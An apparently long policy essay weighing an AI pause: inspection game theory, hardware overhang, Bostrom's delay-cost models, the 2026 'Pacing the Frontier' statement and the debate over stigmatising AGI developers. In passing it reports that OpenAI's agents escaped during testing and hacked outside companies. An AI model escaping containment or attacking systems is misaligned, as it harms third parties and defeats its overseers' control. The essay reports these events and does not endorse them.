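Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its word. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a country that races in secret, early enough for its rival to join the race on equal terms. A cheat who gets caught scores 33 instead of 50, and the country it tried to cheat scores 33 instead of 16. With the higher risks, holding back becomes A's better choice if there is at least an 11% chance that B will hold back too, down from 57%. With the lower risks, cheating remains the better choice unless inspectors catch about nine cheats in ten.

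A government that is frightened of AI can therefore accept fairly mediocre inspections, while one that is only mildly worried would need nearly perfect ones. This may partly explain why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether a treaty could work.

Bostrom suggests a modest version of a pause, in which the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. It is easier to check that a data centre is idle than to check what a busy one is computing. For busy centres, the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, cites MIRI research finding that a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if the developer reports enough information. Inspectors could rerun a sample and see whether it matched what the developer had declared.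 Carlsmith mentions a cruder safeguard, in which countries build data centres to be easy to attack if the agreement collapses.

All of this works better if frontier training needs huge, conspicuous sites, which Kaplan's figures for Anthropic make less certain.

### Chips and algorithms pile up

A hardware overhang is computing power that accumulates while developers cannot use it to train bigger models. When the pause ends, they can use all of it at once, along with any better algorithms researchers have found in the meantime. If governments ban large training runs for two years while algorithms keep improving sixfold a year and the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year, the first models after the ban could have 144 times (36 × 4) the effective computing power of the last ones before it.

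Without a two-year pause, developers would release several generations of models in that time, and people would have a chance to find the problems with each before the next arrived. Bostrom fears that a sudden jump could be riskier than steady progress. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control those models any more.

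But the figure of 144 is probably too high. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, though they would still need some to serve customers. Researchers would also find fewer improvements without large experiments to test them. And developers would probably have reached the same level sooner without the pause, so the pause takes away the practice they would have gained along the way. Governments could restore some of that practice by raising the limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

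The objection is strongest against a pause that restricts only the size of training runs. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts chips and research, which would reduce the overhang but make the plan much more intrusive.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Some safety researchers worry that a pause would leave them studying the wrong systems. They have to guess how AGI will work until it exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after a developer has a system ready but before it is widely deployed. In his main scenarios, safety work at first cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year, for about four months. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, to 5 or 10% for the next five years, and finally to 2%.

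With these rates, waiting a few months at the right moment can be worth more than waiting years beforehand. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, he chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

His plan also requires the leading developer to stop when stopping is hardest. Bostrom says any lead today is a few months at most. A finished system might be dangerous before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped during testing.

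There is a good case for both kinds of time. Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the alignment research, but that research will still take time, so developers will need to slow down even if it goes well. He rejects the idea that safety researchers should drop technical work to campaign for restraint. Most pause proposals would leave existing models available for study, and these are far more capable than anything researchers had when campaigners first called for a pause in 2023.

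### Surveillance, force and concentrated power

Stopping everyone from building superintelligence requires monitoring everyone who could build it. Bostrom worries that the agency doing the monitoring could push the world in a totalitarian direction. Loosening the controls would reduce that risk, but AI development would then continue wherever governments were least cooperative. Carlsmith worries most that many forms of international restraint would concentrate AI development among very few actors, and that careless restraint could give authoritarian governments the advantage.

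This objection also concerns the use of force. If a country refuses to stop and sanctions fail, other countries must either let it continue or threaten something worse than sanctions. MIRI accepts that governments might have to sabotage a rogue project. A nuclear-armed government could treat that as an act of war.

Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that an unrestrained race could also give a handful of people enormous power, and that the monitoring could be fairly light at first because frontier AI still depends on a small supply chain for its chips. The objection is much weaker within a single country. Carlsmith notes that governments already require detailed safety evidence for nuclear power and commercial flight, and thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to provide at least as much.

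The surveillance a pause needs depends mainly on its length and scope. A six-month suspension of the largest American and Chinese training runs would need inspectors at a limited number of sites. A ban lasting decades would need far more surveillance, because training would keep getting cheaper.

### A pause that never ends

Bostrom thinks a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent without anyone formally deciding that it should. Officials would get little credit for allowing a dangerous technology and a lot of blame if it went wrong. A worldwide ban would be especially hard to lift, because no country could continue development and show that the fears were exaggerated.

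He thinks the danger also depends on how the pause comes about. If governments impose it for practical reasons, they may lift it when those reasons no longer apply. They are less likely to lift it if it results from a mass movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence". This matters to campaigners who want both a temporary pause and a lasting stigma, since the stigma could keep the pause in place after the conditions for ending it had been met.

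Finke's five-year cap would avoid this by expiring unless countries renewed it, but a known end date brings back the overhang problem. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

A pause can also come too early. If people decide it achieved nothing, they may refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Unheeded warnings carry a similar risk, because the people who gave them lose credibility if no disaster follows.

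### What a year of delay costs

Superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would result in 62 million deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk by about three-quarters of a point.

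Bostrom counts years of life instead. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching gives people longer lives on average whenever

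(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%.

The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Suppose the risk today is 20%. Launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. If they wait a year, they get roughly one more year of ordinary life, but about 2.5% of them die before the launch, which is the annual death rate in Bostrom's model. To make up for those deaths, the risk has to fall to about 18%.

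This death rate is much too high for a short delay. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are not yet at an age when many die. At the actual rate, the risk would have to fall by only about half a percentage point.

The answer changes again if the aim is to preserve humanity, including future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of building superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and finds that accepting a few percent of AI risk could be rational. If those other dangers posed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, even a very small gain in safety would justify a year's delay.

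| What counts | Assumed loss from waiting a year | Fall in AI risk needed, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 2 points |
| The same, at the actual death rate | 0.75% of them die | 0.5 points |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.1 points |

### Which assumptions drive Bostrom's result

Bostrom's result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching, would drop from 97% to 33%.

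Bostrom's assumptions about how people value the future also matter. With a 50% risk that safety research reduces by 1% of its current level each year, the best choice in his basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, the best choice becomes waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is once again to launch immediately.

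Bostrom's model can also support a long pause if the risk is high and safety research is effective. With a 50% risk that safety research cuts by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, even though the model counts only people alive today. With a 20% risk and the same rate of progress, it is eight months. These delays start when superintelligence is ready to launch, so they are not a reason to stop today. Bostrom adds that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

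The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to what the calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that most people would reject even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that they also care about future generations. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a gamble. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people alive today, and says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. In 2003, he showed that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if future generations count.

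A pause would also cost money. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that shares make up a record third of American wealth. Existing models would still earn revenue during a pause, but investors have paid for the future models they expect. Bostrom fears that a recession would make people more pessimistic and quicker to fight over what was left. Supporters of a pause can reply that economies recover from crashes, but this is a good answer only if the risk of irreversible harm is substantial.

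### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question the assumption, shared by many AI executives and their fiercest critics, that more capable models will transform society almost automatically. The researchers consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than progress in the models will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

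In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Someone who wants patients to benefit sooner should also ask how to speed up testing. If trials are holding up new treatments, a one-year pause in model development would delay those treatments by less than a year, which weakens the objection that a pause would delay AI's benefits.

If highly capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, the case for relying on a pause is weaker. They therefore want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

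They are also less impressed by signs that AI is speeding up AI research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and messier, open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled applies to well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true.

Their argument works best for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as job losses, and less well for agents that act on their own. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July had not chosen to adopt them. Resilience still matters, because better security would have helped the companies, but nobody can recover from extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will also want a way to slow development.

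### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also said that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

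They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the aim as being able to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

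akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. A count that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and about 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's AI company was notably absent.

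OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help develop ways to do so. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

Companies have practical reasons to want the government involved. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether the world would ever need to slow down, but considered it negligent not to have a plan. Ball thought a plan could start with just the United States and China.

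### Objections to the statement

Soares called the statement progress but thought it badly understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also objected to the word "pace" and wanted the signatories to say that society might need the option to stop. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop".

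Others objected to the whole idea. According to thezvi, some critics saw any groundwork for an international deal as a step towards tyranny, and some thought the companies were really after profit. A reader commenting on thezvi's post doubted the idea would work, because the US government did not want international bodies making decisions about military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who had little political influence when they opposed the nuclear weapons they had built. But another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such statements were very useful because they give officials cover to act.

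Some signatories also had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors kept advancing, a position close to Bessent's.

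Preparing to slow down is easier to defend than a pause, because it takes few resources and commits nobody to stopping. It would also help answer the objection about rivals, since better inspections make an agreement safer to join. But a company can support preparation indefinitely without changing anything it does.

The signatories also left open when anyone should use the tools. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers pause together if tests found dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the statement, would require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus before anyone used the tools. These conditions would guard against a needless slowdown, but governments might not reach a consensus in time if AI research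 accelerates as quickly as the signatories fear.

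## The case for stigmatising AGI developers

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks that making AGI development shameful would slow it faster than treaties and inspections, which take years to negotiate. He first described how this could happen in an essay for a 2023 contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on how likely AGI was by 2043. Miller thought many forecasters concentrated on the technical difficulty and assumed that the supply of money and talent would keep growing. He expected the public to turn against AI strongly enough to reverse that growth.

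In the essay, Miller forecast a backlash but said he took no position on whether it would be good or bad. By 2025 he was calling for one. Someone can find the forecast plausible and still think campaigning for a backlash is unwise.

### How a backlash could starve the field

Miller expected everyday harms, more than arguments about extinction, to start the backlash. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs to AI would have the education, savings and spare time to organise. Deepfake pornography and customised chatbot lovers would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists and stalkers would find violent uses for AI. People had already learned to fear artificial minds from novels and films since *Frankenstein*, so campaigners would only have to connect that fear to the news.

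When people see an activity as evil, not just unwise, they tend to treat everyone involved in it as morally tainted. Miller thought this stigma could spread from the researchers to those around them and cut off four things the researchers need.

Talent is the most direct of these. Miller imagined AI researchers losing friends and spouses and struggling to find a landlord. Most could move to well-paid work in cybersecurity or gaming, and he thought many would. People who study the genetics of behaviour or sex differences have faced hostility for decades and, he says, have learned to live with it, whereas AI researchers are used to admiration. His argument assumes that AI researchers care what the public thinks of them, but an engineer whose friends and neighbours all work in AI can ignore a good deal of contempt. It also assumes that companies would struggle to replace the people who left.

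Stigma could also drive investors away. Many already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and Miller expected them to add AI. A company such as Google or Microsoft would then lose shareholders because of a much smaller AI organisation it owned or backed, and would have to sell or close that organisation to save its share price. This assumes that AI is a small, detachable part of the business, which was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 podcast interview with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Liron Shapira says that Anthropic alone is worth more than a trillion dollars. An investor who wanted to avoid AI entirely would now have to avoid a large part of the stock market.

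Suppliers might also withdraw. Miller's list includes chip makers, cloud providers, lawyers, banks, caterers and janitors, any of whom might drop an AI company to protect their own reputation. He assumes that they value their reputation more than the contract. That could be true of a caterer, but Nvidia would find it much harder to do without AI companies' business, and those companies need chips more than they need catering.

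Lastly, developers need legal permission. Miller thought governments would find it easier to ban work that voters already despised, and that prosecutors could use existing laws against reckless endangerment in the meantime. An international ban would require people in both China and the United States to condemn the work. If the stigma took hold in only one country, it could weaken that country's companies without affecting their rivals.

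People may be starting to see AI in moral terms. Michael Inzlicht, introducing a 2026 guest post by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, writes that her research shows attitudes to AI shifting from preferences to judgements of good and evil. But people can condemn a technology without condemning its developers, and Miller's forecast will come true only if they condemn both.

### From forecast to campaign

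In September 2025 Miller told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. The published text, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, calls for strict regulations and treaties, and for a global campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build superintelligence. He wanted his audience to regard such people as traitors to their species and their nation.

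He went further on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as geoffreymiller. He wrote that elections and treaties would not stop development fast enough, so campaigners needed stigma "right now". He also thought stigma would work better than a boycott, because hundreds of millions of people will not give up Gmail or Windows, but anyone who knows a developer can show their disapproval today.

This mechanism is much smaller than the one in Miller's 2023 essay. Friends can shun an engineer immediately, but banks, chip makers and legislatures will act only after a large part of the public has changed its mind. In 2023 Miller expected job losses to take five to twenty years to provoke a backlash. His claim that stigma works quickly therefore depends almost entirely on its effect on talent.

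Miller has not always been clear about whom to stigmatise. Some of his posts extend the stigma to investors, lobbyists, people who defend AGI companies online, and safety researchers those companies employ. When another user objected to targeting everyone associated with AGI, Miller largely agreed, and said he had no quarrel with narrow products such as self-driving cars. He advises a matchmaking company that uses AI.

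### Sincerity

Miller argues that people who refuse to condemn developers make their own warnings hard to believe. A parent whose children were in danger would denounce whoever threatened them and rally the neighbours. Some people who worry about AI say that the companies may kill every child on Earth but stay friends and housemates with the staff, so an onlooker could reasonably conclude that they do not mean it.

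Elmore calls this gap a "missing mood". She told Shapira that if AI is so dangerous, people will wonder why nobody is protesting in the street, and that her small protests in San Francisco helped supply the missing reaction. She is suspicious of commentators who expect AI to kill everyone but gush about the latest model. Shapira admitted he enjoys using Anthropic's coding tool and owns AI stocks. Elmore said investing in these companies was "playing with fire" and morally corrupting.

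Miller is right that people judge beliefs by behaviour, but campaigners can show in other ways that they believe in the danger. They can march, resign, sell their shares or give up a product they like, and most of these require more sacrifice than an insult does. They can also condemn the work in the strongest terms without calling everyone who does it evil. Miller doubts that this would be enough, because moral judgements naturally attach to people and not to abstract forces such as competition.

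### Laws, norms and the silent majority

In 2023 Miller wrote that global regulation of AI is probably impossible without global stigma. He cited the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning, which he thinks were fairly easy to achieve once the public was horrified.

Norms would also help governments enforce a ban like the one MIRI proposes, which would rely partly on informants. Programmers have much more reason to report a colleague if they think the colleague's work could kill people than if they consider the rules pointless. Miller expected ordinary people to do much of this watching, which he thought would make a totalitarian surveillance state unnecessary, but it would also mean that neighbours inform on one another.

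Laws can shape norms too, since some people disapprove of an activity more once it is illegal. Miller accepts that stigma and regulation reinforce each other. Campaigners could therefore start by lobbying legislators and expect some stigma to follow.

Miller thinks most people already worry about AI but do not realise how many others agree. Suppose 70 out of 100 neighbours disapprove of an engineer's job, and each would say so if they thought at least 50 others felt the same. If they all guess that only 20 do, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm their guess. A well-publicised poll or a large march could lead them to speak up without changing anyone's opinion. It would make their disapproval what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too.

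Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80% of the public supports PauseAI US's platform, depending on the question. But supporting a regulation demands much less of people than shunning a neighbour. If only 15 of the 100 neighbours were willing to shun someone, publicity would reveal that most would not enforce the stigma.

### Pay and status

Miller argues that the history of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how money undermines good intentions. He recalls that many people who worried about AI supported first OpenAI and then Anthropic, and says that each company went on to break most of its safety commitments. Their chief executives became billionaires, and he thinks almost anyone in their position would have found reasons to carry on. Campaigners cannot take away developers' salaries or shares, but they can try to make the job less admired.

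Some invented figures illustrate how strong the stigma would have to be. Suppose an engineer earns $900,000 a year at an AI company and could earn $400,000 elsewhere. If the jobs are otherwise equally attractive, the engineer will leave only if the stigma feels worse than losing $500,000 a year. The company could also raise pay to offset the stigma. An extra $100,000 a year for each of 2,000 researchers would cost it $200 million a year, or 0.02% of a trillion-dollar valuation.

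Extra pay may not help much, though, if an engineer's parents are ashamed of them. Loss of status could also affect potential recruits more than current employees, because recruits have no shares to give up and no colleagues to disappoint.

### What staff are responsible for

Miller and Elmore think that stigmatising AGI developers is useful and that the developers deserve it. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller says that every chief executive of a major AI company has warned of serious extinction risks from superintelligence. He compares building it to playing Russian roulette with all of humanity, most of whom never agreed to play. On this view, developers do wrong by imposing this risk, even if nobody dies.

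Chief executives are the easiest to blame because they know the risks and set the company's course. Engineers decide much less, but Miller thinks high pay increases their culpability, because someone who takes a fortune to ignore their doubts has made a personal choice. Skilled engineers can usually find other well-paid work, so they cannot easily claim they had no alternative.

Many would say that refusing the job changes nothing, because somebody less careful would take it. Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk* (2026), calls this the Anthropic Defense, after the defendants at Nuremberg who said they were following orders, and sums it up as "the counterfactual made me do it". She told Shapira that the companies can construct whatever counterfactual suits them. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had held back, so their claims can't be disproved.

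The defence that someone else would do the work anyway is sometimes true. One resignation hardly slows a company that can replace an engineer within a week. But the company could not replace a thousand engineers that quickly, and if they all reason this way, they all stay. A stigma might help by giving them the same reason to refuse at the same time.

Safety researchers can argue that their work makes AI less dangerous. Critics respond that it overlaps with capabilities work. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers came out of alignment research and helped make chatbots marketable. Even research with no commercial use may reassure the public that the company has the risks under control. A safety researcher's share of the blame therefore depends largely on whether their work reduces risk more than it adds to it by helping the company move faster.

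### Elmore and the "sellouts"

Elmore aims much of her criticism at safety-minded people who join the companies. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was going to Anthropic. In a post about the decision, he wrote that companies like Anthropic had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded "Sellout", and later told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that a moral philosopher should know better.

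Elmore believes that hiring Carlsmith also helped Anthropic by reassuring other employees that they were right to be there. He was a much-loved figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She thinks Anthropic needs its staff to believe in its mission and sometimes makes gestures, such as talking about the option of a pause, to relieve their doubts. She describes this as a feeling and does not claim inside knowledge. If she is right, a campaign that makes employees uneasy could influence management even if nobody resigns.

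Shapira objected to Elmore's habit of guessing at people's motives in public, since some of her guesses will be wrong. Elmore answered that the AI industry depends on getting the benefit of the doubt. She said that if she politely asks people whether they have considered the risks, they give her a justification they have refined for years. So she tries to provoke them into examining themselves. She also wants the audience to stop deferring to them. An accusation could easily achieve only one of these aims, for example by persuading onlookers while making its target more defiant.

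Elmore relies on stigma less than Miller does. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to elected officials. She objects that safety researchers either work for the companies or need their permission to study the models. In her view, insiders and friendly commentators become like a bank regulator whose office is in the bank and whose friends all work there.

### How outsiders might help insiders

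In 2023 Elmore argued that pressure from outside helps people trying to change an industry from within. Her example was animal welfare, a cause she had worked on. The Humane League asks food companies to sign welfare pledges and also protests against them, while more radical activists break into factory farms at night to film conditions. Such publicity gives companies more reason to sign a moderate pledge. Researchers who study protest call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the radicals discredit the moderates.

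Elmore expected something similar in AI. An independent evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models has to stay on good terms with the company. If the public distrusted the company enough, the company might beg the evaluator to test its models.

This is hard to reconcile with telling safety researchers to quit, because outside pressure can strengthen employees who argue for delay only if they still work at the company. The pressure could still help independent evaluators and government officials, whom Elmore would probably trust more than employees.

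### A way back, and a limit

Miller wrote in 2025 that campaigners should offer developers a path to redemption after months of shame, despair and ostracism. Developers could blow the whistle on their former employers, tell the public what they had seen, and join the fight against superintelligence.

People would have little reason to leave the industry if the stigma followed them out. Campaigners can welcome a former OpenAI engineer, but they cannot make a landlord or an estranged brother do the same. Miller also has campaigners offer this welcome later, which is odd for someone who mainly wants people to quit, since they might quit sooner if the offer came at the start.

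Elmore makes a harsher version of the offer. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagines that humanity survives an AI disaster and an angry public then puts the developers on trial, perhaps in Berkeley. She told Shapira that she wanted people at the companies to picture this and leave while they could, and that those who helped fix the problem might avoid prison. She wanted an international court and rejected vigilante justice.

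Miller also rejects violence, arguing in his 2023 essay that it is almost always counterproductive because activists who use it lose their moral advantage. In the discussion that followed, he said the main challenge would be to find "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone got hurt. Two years later, writing as geoffreymiller, he insisted that stigma is not violence because it only takes away status and prestige.

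The two are different, but an intense stigma could still put people in danger. The same 2023 essay imagines a public that sees AI researchers as no better than mass murderers, and bodyguards and police who are too disgusted to protect them. Such researchers would be unsafe even if every campaigner were peaceful. No one can keep stigma at the right level either, because millions of people decide separately how to treat its targets, and one violent person is enough to harm a researcher.

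### If the risk is 1%, 10% or 50%

Miller puts the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction at well over 50%. Elmore told Shapira that her estimate of disaster was probably 50 to 60%, but that she would find the risk intolerable even if disaster were less likely than not. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, or even 1%, could agree with her that developers are wrong to impose it on the whole world without consent, unless they think the benefits are worth it.

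A developer's blame also depends on what they believe about the danger. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 10% and carries on is knowingly risking other people's lives, whereas an engineer who sincerely thinks it is one in a million is not, though they may be badly wrong. The moral case is therefore strongest against people like Amodei and Carlsmith, who take the danger seriously. A campaign that followed this logic would direct most of its anger at the developers who most share its view of the danger.

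Whether stigma is worth trying depends partly on how it changes the risk of extinction and how long it delays superintelligence. Suppose it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a twentieth, perhaps by slowing the companies down, and a 40% chance of raising it by a twentieth, perhaps by driving out their more careful staff. On average, it lowers the risk by a hundredth of its present level. Suppose also that it delays superintelligence by a month. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all deaths, the expected loss of life from the delay is about 5 million multiplied by the chance that superintelligence turns out to be safe.

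| Risk of extinction | Average lives saved by lowering the risk | Average lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 million | 5.1 million |
| 10% | 8.2 million | 4.7 million |
| 50% | 41 million | 2.6 million |

With these invented numbers, stigma is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above about 6%. Someone who expects much smaller benefits from superintelligence would lose little from a delay and might support stigma even if they put the risk at 1%.

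All of this assumes that stigma is more likely to help than to backfire. If the two probabilities are swapped, every figure in the middle column becomes a loss, and the loss is largest for someone who puts the risk at 50%.

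## The case against stigmatising them, and narrower proposals

Many of the people who argue against Miller agree with him about the danger. He made his 2025 call for stigma under a LessWrong post in which Nate Soares of MIRI urged people to speak about AI risk with more courage. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people who had protested outside AI companies joined the discussion. Hardly anyone defended the race to superintelligence, but participants disagreed about whether calling the people in it evil would slow it down and whether the accusation was true.

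### Who has to listen

A commenter called Knight argued that stigma works only on a captive audience, because developers who can easily ignore their critics will do so. Knight said moral condemnation never stopped scientists from building nuclear weapons, though many of those scientists resembled today's AI researchers. Physicists did shun Edward Teller, but for speaking against Robert Oppenheimer, who then lost his security clearance, rather than for championing the hydrogen bomb.

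Miller replied that stigma had been central to almost every successful moral movement. Campaigners had stigmatised slavery, vivisection, misogyny and homophobia, and later chemical weapons and landmines. He added that a ban needs police and soldiers willing to enforce it, and they will not use force against developers unless they believe the ban is righteous. Knight found the examples persuasive enough to stop dismissing the idea. But the examples show only that successful movements used stigma. Some struggling movements use it too, such as militant veganism, which was Knight's own example.

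Campaigners can put pressure on developers who belong to their own social circles. In a 2022 forum debate about shunning capabilities researchers, one participant thought it could work because effective altruists care a lot about their standing with each other. Another pointed out that leading machine-learning researchers want to impress a different group of peers. If both are right, campaigners can most easily shame the employees who already worry about AI.

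### A minority that calls people evil

Knight still objected to the timing. When campaigners call someone evil, onlookers have to decide whether that person is a villain or the campaigners are fanatics, and both sides lose standing. Disapproval does seem to deter people from eating meat where most people are vegetarian, as in parts of India, but calling meat-eaters murderers where vegetarians are rare mostly hurts the vegetarians. Knight thought a movement with 1% support should use its credibility to win more support, especially if its warnings already sound like science fiction.

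Miller thought most people already agreed with his side but didn't realise how many others did too. Knight had seen a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed, and was baffled that supporters could seem to be both a majority and a tiny minority. One explanation is that people can support the cause in a survey and still be put off by campaigners who shout at engineers.

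Another commenter thought the comparison with meat was unfair because calling meat murder accuses nearly everyone, whereas very few people build frontier AI. Knight accepted this and suggested a closer parallel with researchers who work on nuclear weapons, fossil fuels or tobacco. As far as Knight knew, campaigns against those industries had attacked companies, chief executives and politicians but had rarely targeted researchers. Campaigns against vivisection may be an exception, but Miller's plan to stigmatise ordinary technical staff has few close precedents.

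### Miller and Barak

Boaz Barak does alignment work at OpenAI, follows LessWrong and had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. When he joined the discussion, the other commenters were debating what makes a person evil, and had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. One of them quoted a description of Eichmann's careerism and hinted that it also fitted people at AI companies.

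Barak said he was one of the people the stigma was meant to deter, and doubted it would work. The Holocaust had wiped out much of his extended family, and he found the comparison abhorrent. He did not look forward to dealing with people who made it, whether or not they boycotted him. He likened the tactic to the animal-rights group PETA's campaigns for veganism, which he did not think were very effective, and said that radicals often delay the causes they support.

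Miller objected to being called a radical. He said he saw the same significant risk of extinction as the leaders of every major AI company, and that the radicals were the people willing to run that risk for a vague promise of utopia. Another user told Barak that people who believe AI may kill everyone can hardly avoid concluding that its developers are doing enormous harm. That user respected employees who treat their jobs as a momentous responsibility and wished Barak did too. Barak answered that he worked on alignment because he took the risk seriously, but would not accept Nazi comparisons.

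This was one conversation, and people who are told to feel ashamed have a motive to say that shame does not work. But Barak was already reading his critics' forum and buying their book, and they argued with him about Eichmann rather than OpenAI. Soares asked people to avoid the question of whether AI employees are evil. Miller was less troubled by the hostility, and had already told another commenter that he wanted to polarise people because a decade of respectful conversation between developers and safety experts had failed.

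### Who quits first

If stigma mainly hurts people with a conscience, they may be the ones who leave. A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, some of whom are "careful", meaning they worry about catastrophe and try to prevent it through their work. Stigma causes A of the careful researchers and B of the others to quit. The company fills a fraction r of the vacancies, always with people who are not careful.

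Count the delay from each unfilled job as one unit of benefit. Each careful researcher who quits also takes away some safety, worth v units. Stigma then does more good than harm if

(1 − r)(A + B) > vA.

Dividing both sides by A shows that v has to be below (1 − r)(1 + B/A). In the table, the company fills half its vacancies and half the careful researchers quit.

| Careful staff at first | Careful who quit | Others who quit | Fall in total staff | Careful share afterwards | Stigma helps if v is below |
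|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 195 | 10% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 200 | 100 | 12 | 5.6% | 10.6% | 0.56 |
| 200 | 100 | 160 | 13% | 11.5% | 1.3 |

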